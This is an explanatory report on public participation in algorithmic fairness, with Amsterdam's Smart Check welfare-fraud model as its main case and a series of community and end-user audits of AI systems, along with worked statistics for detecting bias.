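Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so a person can see how much each one raised or lowered a score. It had 15 inputs, including an applicant's total assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any bias in the investigators' judgements.

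In the autumn of 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The council's comments led the city to use fewer inputs and to drop some that might cause bias, including age. But after two more meetings the members still opposed the project. In March 2022 they wrote that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. They said using an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. They then took no further part. The city carried on with the project, which its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved.

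The first bias results came two months later. On recent applications, the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

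To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 needed investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. The developers could give each of the 40 a weight of 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 and each of the 60 a weight of 50 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.83. They would then give the remaining Western cases a weight of 0.83 and the remaining non-Western cases a weight of 1.25. In the weighted records, half of each group would need investigating, so the model would be less likely to use nationality, or anything correlated with it, as a sign of risk.

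This almost removed the gap between nationalities in tests, and the model also seemed about 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The developers did not try to correct other gaps, and the one for full-time parents grew.

From June to August 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were barely more likely to be right. It now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold for flagging too low, because over half of the training cases had needed investigating, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. A higher threshold would have meant fewer flags, but nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed.

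Chance may partly explain this. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, the z-test would give 1.4, which is not significant, whereas rates of 20 and 24.4 per cent would give a significant result of 2.1. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year to test and refine the model, but acknowledged that the city could not say definitely that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

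The council's influence fits Arnstein's placation rung, because its members changed the inputs but could not stop a project that the city had started two years before consulting them. They withdrew when the city would not stop, so they were absent when the developers found the bias and chose which groups to correct for. No bias test could answer their main objection, since a model can treat every group alike and still subject too many people to investigation. The 3 per cent figure does not settle whether too many people are investigated, because Smart Check looked for honest mistakes as well as fraud.

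The city's own analysts found the bias against migrants, and there is no record of the council predicting which groups the model would wrongly flag, so the case does not show that giving the council more power would have produced a fair model. Stopping the pilot did not end discrimination either. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had now measured, and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the subject. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said the council had always called the existing process discriminatory. The city did not measure that discrimination until it wanted a baseline for a model.

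### Are the participants representative?

People who join a panel may not speak for everyone the system affects. De Koning thought the Participation Council was too emotional about the benefits system ever to approve Smart Check, and few recipients have time for a series of meetings about software. Developers' habits make the problem worse. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined 37 AI projects and found that they mostly recruited people who would use a system's output or supply and label its data, and that researchers usually did the recruiting. Some researchers Delgado's team interviewed used stand-ins, such as teachers for children or a company's employees for a wider ethnic or social group.

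How much it matters whether participants are representative depends on their task. Even one unrepresentative parent can suggest that a city compare parents with other applicants, and the city can then check the data to see whether she was right. Representativeness matters more when participants choose between two kinds of error, because a panel of parents might prefer a rule that helps them at the expense of migrants. Officials who decide alone are not representative of welfare recipients either. For that decision, it makes sense to select panel members from all the main groups, pay them for their time and publish any disagreement.

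### Can consultation make things worse?

Consultation can make a system look legitimate without giving anyone power over it. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), by Sloane and colleagues, calls this "participation-washing". It distinguishes three kinds of participation: work, such as labelling data; consultation; and justice, which requires a genuine, long-term relationship. Arnstein had made the same complaint about city planning, where empty participation "allows the powerholders to claim that all sides were considered". At a New Haven meeting she describes, officials asked residents to raise their hands if they favoured a health clinic, then treated the vote as participation in planning.

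Token consultation can hide bias as well as excuse it. A regulator who reads that a developer consulted disabled people may look less closely at how the system treats them. A late start is one warning sign. *The urban right to AI* (2026) notes that people tend to find participation tokenistic when it begins after the developer has fixed the goals and data. Developers can reduce the risk by saying at the outset which decisions are open, including whether to build the system, and by publishing the objections they reject. If no important decisions are open, it would be more honest to call the consultation user research.

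### Would better statistics do the same job?

Amsterdam's experience gives some support to the view that careful testing matters more than participation. Analysts found the bias against migrants by comparing groups, and journalists found the gap for parents the same way. Neither finding required giving welfare recipients a vote. A city would prevent a good deal of harm if it tested every group in its records, checked the results again in live use and stopped when they were bad.

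But such a city would still have to choose the outcome, the groups and the measure of error before it could calculate anything. It would also learn about some harms too late to prevent them. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts points out that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened, and argues that preventing it means dealing with its deeper causes.

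Participants' knowledge is most useful for small groups, where statistical tests are least able to detect bias. If only 12 deaf people apply for a benefit in a year, one of them might still notice that the system counts missed phone calls as a failure to cooperate. A developer can then check and change that rule without waiting for enough deaf applicants to produce a statistically significant result.

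## Do audits by affected communities find what experts miss?

End-user and community audits do raise problems that experts have overlooked, but they seldom measure whether a system treats groups differently, and the main studies from 2026 report no change to any system in use. In these audits, people who use a system or live with its decisions pool their suspicions, turn them into tests, collect evidence and report it to someone who can act. An audit might begin, for example, when a deaf claimant notices that a system penalises missed phone calls.

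### Seventeen people and a comment filter

Lam, Gordon and colleagues built a website called IndieLabel to widen the range of problems that audits test for (*End-User Audits*, 2022). The website is for auditing the Perspective API, a model that scores online comments for toxicity. Publishers such as the New York Times use the scores to flag comments for a moderator or reject them automatically.

Seventeen people without technical training tried the website. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes how it works. An auditor first rates about 20 comments on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". In about 30 seconds, the software learns to predict how she would rate a much larger set. So few ratings are enough because the toxicity model's training data include each original rater's scores. The software looks for raters who agreed with her and uses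 their other scores to predict hers, much as a film site recommends films.

The auditor then picks a topic, such as comments containing a particular insult, and sees where the model's output differs from her own judgment. She selects examples, notes why she thinks the model got them wrong, and produces a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

The participants found problems that expert audits of the Perspective API had already identified, as well as others that had received little attention. The model missed veiled hate, which stigmatises a group without using obvious slurs. It also wrongly flagged slurs reclaimed by the groups they target, and comments on sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault.

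This is good evidence that users add something, because the researchers could compare the results with earlier expert audits. But nobody gave a team of experts the same tool and half an hour to use it. The predictions may also be least accurate for an auditor whose views few of the original raters shared. This kind of audit shows only that a model disagrees with one person, not that it treats one group's comments worse than another's.

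### Teachers in Hawai'i

Hawai'i requires its public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and its teachers are quickly adopting chatbots. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes four one-hour workshops with 22 elementary-school teachers on O'ahu. The teachers saw real output from ChatGPT and Gemini, including a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, a chat in which Captain Cook described his voyages as feats of navigation, and a picture of a modern Hawaiian classroom.

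The teachers named five kinds of problem: factual errors, shallow references to the culture, history told from a Western point of view, a lack of diversity, and a tendency to treat Hawaiian culture as a thing of the past. One caught ChatGPT mixing up two traditional stories about Maui. Others said the classroom looked like one from the 1980s and that all its pupils seemed to be Polynesian, although many of their own pupils are white.

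An accuracy test could catch that the pineapple puzzle has no whole-number answer (one child would have picked 4.8 pineapples), but it would miss what offended most of the teachers, who associate pineapples with the colonisation of the islands and see them constantly in AI output. However, the researchers had chosen the puzzle and already considered it offensive, so problems that the teachers raised from their own work, such as the muddled stories, are better evidence of what teachers can discover.

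Most auditing tools assume that an answer is either right or wrong. A traditional story can have several legitimate versions, so these teachers wanted to see who wrote a source and who had taught that person. The researchers had planned to build a general auditing tool for teachers across Hawai'i, but after the workshops they dropped that plan and published a design for a locally controlled tool.

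### Four imaginary systems

For *Queering the Audits* (2026), Pranav, Valentine and colleagues ran a 90-minute workshop at EurIPS 2025, an AI conference. Sixteen queer attendees split into four groups, and each group spent 30 minutes examining a hypothetical system using a worksheet.

One group considered a chatbot for queer teenagers, trained on transcripts of therapy sessions. Clinical writing has a history of treating queer identities as illnesses, and the group feared that the chatbot would learn this from the transcripts. If it did, a test of how closely it resembled a human therapist would score biased answers higher. The group also acknowledged that the chatbot might be worth the risks for a teenager who had no safe way to see a therapist.

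Another group asked who had defined "sexually explicit" for a filter that removes images. The group examining data labelling suspected that labellers unfamiliar with queer culture mark drag performances and discussions of queer health as harmful but accept equivalent heterosexual content.

All four groups traced harms to the way developers define a problem and collect data. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may have agreed partly because the worksheet asked about those stages. All the participants also had technical backgrounds in AI, so other queer people may notice different harms. The researchers made no comparison with an ordinary audit and accept that they cannot show that one would have missed these harms.

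### ChatGPT in daily use

For *MonitrLLM* (2026), Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues gave 26 US college students a browser extension for reporting on their ChatGPT conversations. The students sent 206 reports over two weeks. Each report linked a conversation to the student's account of how it had gone and a rating out of five. The form also asked what the student had wanted from the conversation.

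The average rating was 4.19, but students' notes or ratings indicated that ChatGPT had not met their goal in 23 per cent of the 194 conversations the researchers could analyse. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and gave a rating of 4, but noted that about a tenth of the answers were inaccurate. A thumbs-up button would have recorded this student as satisfied. Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for single exchanges, so it might also be a mistake to read a long exchange as enthusiasm.

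The students chose which conversations to report, so 23 per cent is not ChatGPT's overall failure rate. The study also did not compare groups of students, so it could not show whether the failures reflected bias. Similar reports could reveal bias if, for example, students who wrote in African American English reported more failures on similar tasks. The researchers wrote the questions, and they say that a fuller community audit would let participants help decide what to ask.

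### A planted fault in a search engine

Lay auditors can miss things too. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, built a search engine for Wikipedia articles and asked 21 people, recruited through a university campus, to examine it in three workshops. For the query "famous doctor", one of its two ranking models got a perfect score on a standard measure of whether relevant pages come first, but participants noticed that the doctors were mostly male and European.

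The relevance score could not have revealed this, but researchers already have other metrics that measure how much exposure a ranking gives each group. The participants also had a hint, because just before the tasks the researchers had shown them results for "chemist" to get them thinking about gender and ethnicity.

Later, the researchers planted a fault by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of an article about a woman, Helen Keaney. This moved the article from 17th place into the top five results for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. Participants had only five results to check, but they accepted them as genuine until the facilitators had prompted them several times. The researchers think participants trusted the model because it had performed well earlier.

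### Suggesting, proving and changing

Supporters of community audits often treat three separate claims as one: that affected people suggest new biases to test, that they can reliably establish whether a bias exists, and that their findings lead to change. A case from Twitter supports all three only if the company's contribution is counted along with the users'. In 2020, users suspected that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and they posted test images to check. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) uses the case to show how ordinary users can start an audit, raise awareness, test their theories and ideally get a remedy.

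Twitter's own tests in 2021 found a small bias in the direction users had suspected. Unlike the users, Twitter had the model and enough photos to measure the bias properly. The company stopped cropping most photos automatically and held a contest for people to find harmful biases in the cropping tool, according to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022). Bad publicity probably helped persuade it to act.

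| Audit | Problem raised | Did anyone measure a difference between groups? | Change to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | Photo cropping favoured white faces | Yes, Twitter did | Twitter stopped most automatic cropping |
| Lam and colleagues | Missed veiled hate, flagged reclaimed slurs | No | None reported |
| Zhao and colleagues | Shallow or dated versions of Hawaiian culture | No | None reported |
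| Pranav and colleagues | Bias in definitions, training data and labels | No | The systems were hypothetical |
| Ojewale and colleagues | Failed tasks behind high ratings | No | None reported |
| Rezk and colleagues | Mostly male, European search results | No | The system was built for the study |

Other research supports the claim that users suggest new tests. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) cites cases in which users found biases in image generators that expert auditors had missed. *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) found that people looking for harmful behaviour in algorithms rely heavily on their own experience of bias. But published successes are weak evidence of how often community audits find nothing new. A fair comparison would give experts and community members the same system and the same number of hours to suggest tests. People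 who did not know who had suggested each test would then run them all.

Noticing a harm also doesn't settle what to do about it. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people recruited online to assess descriptions of government AI systems, drawn from a set of 13. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated the risk from a mistake at 4.33 for a system that detects immigration fraud and 3.20 for one that manages renewable energy. Their ratings broadly matched the researchers' own, which are also opinions. But participants who recognised that a system could harm a group did not reliably choose that group as the one its developers should prioritise.

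### Turning a suspicion into a paired test

A community could test the suspicion about queer and heterosexual content by comparing how a platform's filter treats pairs of written posts. Members collect the kinds of post they have seen disappear and write each one in two versions, such as "Two grooms kissing at last night's wedding" and "A bride and groom kissing at last night's wedding". Someone who did not write the pairs checks them for other differences. Before starting, the group decides what counts as a removal and fixes the number of pairs, so that nobody can stop the test when the results happen to look good.

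The group needs a statistician to say how many pairs are enough. Suppose the filter removes only the queer version in 6 per cent of pairs and only the heterosexual version in 2 per cent, and treats both versions alike in the rest. The results then differ in 8 per cent of pairs, and the gap is 4 percentage points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, the group needs

pairs = (1.96 × √0.08 + 0.84 × √(0.08 − 0.04²))² ÷ 0.04² ≈ 390

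If 20 volunteers wrote 20 pairs each, the group would have 400. It could expect the filter to remove only the queer version 24 times and only the heterosexual version 8 times. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues used to count flipped decisions, would give

(24 − 8)² ÷ (24 + 8) = 8

This test value is well above 3.84, the usual cutoff for statistical significance. With only 50 pairs, the expected counts would be 3 and 1 and the test value would be 1, so the group would probably not detect the bias. If the filter removed only the queer version in 4 per cent of pairs instead of 6, the group would need far more pairs, about 1,170, to detect the bias.

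The statistician could do this arithmetic in minutes but might not know which posts tend to disappear or which wording sounds natural. The volunteers know both but may lack the access they need. A platform might suspend accounts that posted hundreds of near-identical messages, so the group would do better to query the filter directly, with the platform's permission.

Not every suspected bias can be checked with a paired test. A drag performance, for instance, has no exact heterosexual equivalent. The group could instead ask reviewers whether each removed video had broken the platform's written rules, then compare the rate of wrongful removals for drag with the rate for other stage performances. It would need the platform's records to do this.

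### Small samples and unpaid work

Most of these studies used small groups of volunteers. Teachers who dislike AI may have stayed away from the Hawai'i workshops, for example. Even so, a small group has a fair chance of including someone who has met a given problem. If 5 per cent of a community have met a problem, the chance that a random group of 22 people includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95²² = 68 per cent

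For a group of 60, the chance is 95 per cent. The real chance could be higher or lower, because volunteers are not a random sample. People harmed by a system may be keener to take part, or may have less time and less trust in researchers.

The work can also be badly paid. The Hawai'i teachers each received a $40 gift card for an hour, and the search-engine participants received £40 for two and a half hours. The students who reported on ChatGPT for two weeks were entered in a raffle for six $50 gift cards, an average of about $12 per student.

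Some of the work is also distressing. Participants in the queer workshop pointed out that queer data labellers routinely have to read homophobic and transphobic abuse. Community auditors who look for hate speech that a filter has missed would have to read it too. Zhao and colleagues warn against leaving most of the auditing to marginalised people. Some of the teachers in their study already felt they had to double-check everything a chatbot wrote.

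Paying participants properly would help, preferably from a fund that the audited company does not control. Organisers can limit how much abuse each person reads. Once a community has supplied some examples, statisticians and software can do most of the repetitive searching. Working with outsiders also has risks. Some of the Hawaiian-immersion teachers were afraid to put their materials online in case people misused them, so the proposed tool would keep its sources and reports on a local system.

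### Disagreement within a community

Some of the Hawai'i teachers saw no bias in the pineapple puzzle. Some of Lam's participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when it was used as an insult, while others thought it had no place in their community at all. A paired test can show whether a filter treats two posts differently, but not whether a platform should allow a word.

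A vote could easily override the views of the people most affected. *WeAudit* (2025), a study of a system for user audits, recognises that asking others to verify a report may silence minority voices. Zhao and colleagues would let auditors record their reasons and would give more weight to auditors with closer ties to the culture. Somebody would then have to decide which auditors qualify. The teachers did not agree on who should run the tool. One workshop favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third was interested in letting each school decide.

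Developers can still use a report in which the auditors disagree. If the disagreement is about a word, the developer has to choose a policy anyway, and can learn from the report who will object and why.

### A duty to respond

For *WeAudit*, 45 people spent three weeks auditing Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Ten industry practitioners who reviewed the audit reports found them actionable, but that did not commit any company to act. According to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), some user-led audits have persuaded large technology companies to change or stop using an algorithm, and others have prompted lawmakers to propose new policies. Lam told Stanford HAI that when a developer refuses to cooperate, auditors have to rely on public pressure. A small community may struggle to create much public pressure.

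A law could instead require developers to respond. If a report included examples that anyone could repeat, the developer might have 30 days to test them, publish the results, and either fix the problem or explain why it would not. Requiring repeatable examples would filter out many of the weak complaints that developers could reasonably worry about. Without some such duty, community auditors remain on the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, where officials may ignore what they hear.

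The Hawai'i teachers needed a response less, because they mostly wanted help deciding whether to use a particular lesson plan, or AI at all. People screened by a welfare agency's or employer's model rarely have that choice.
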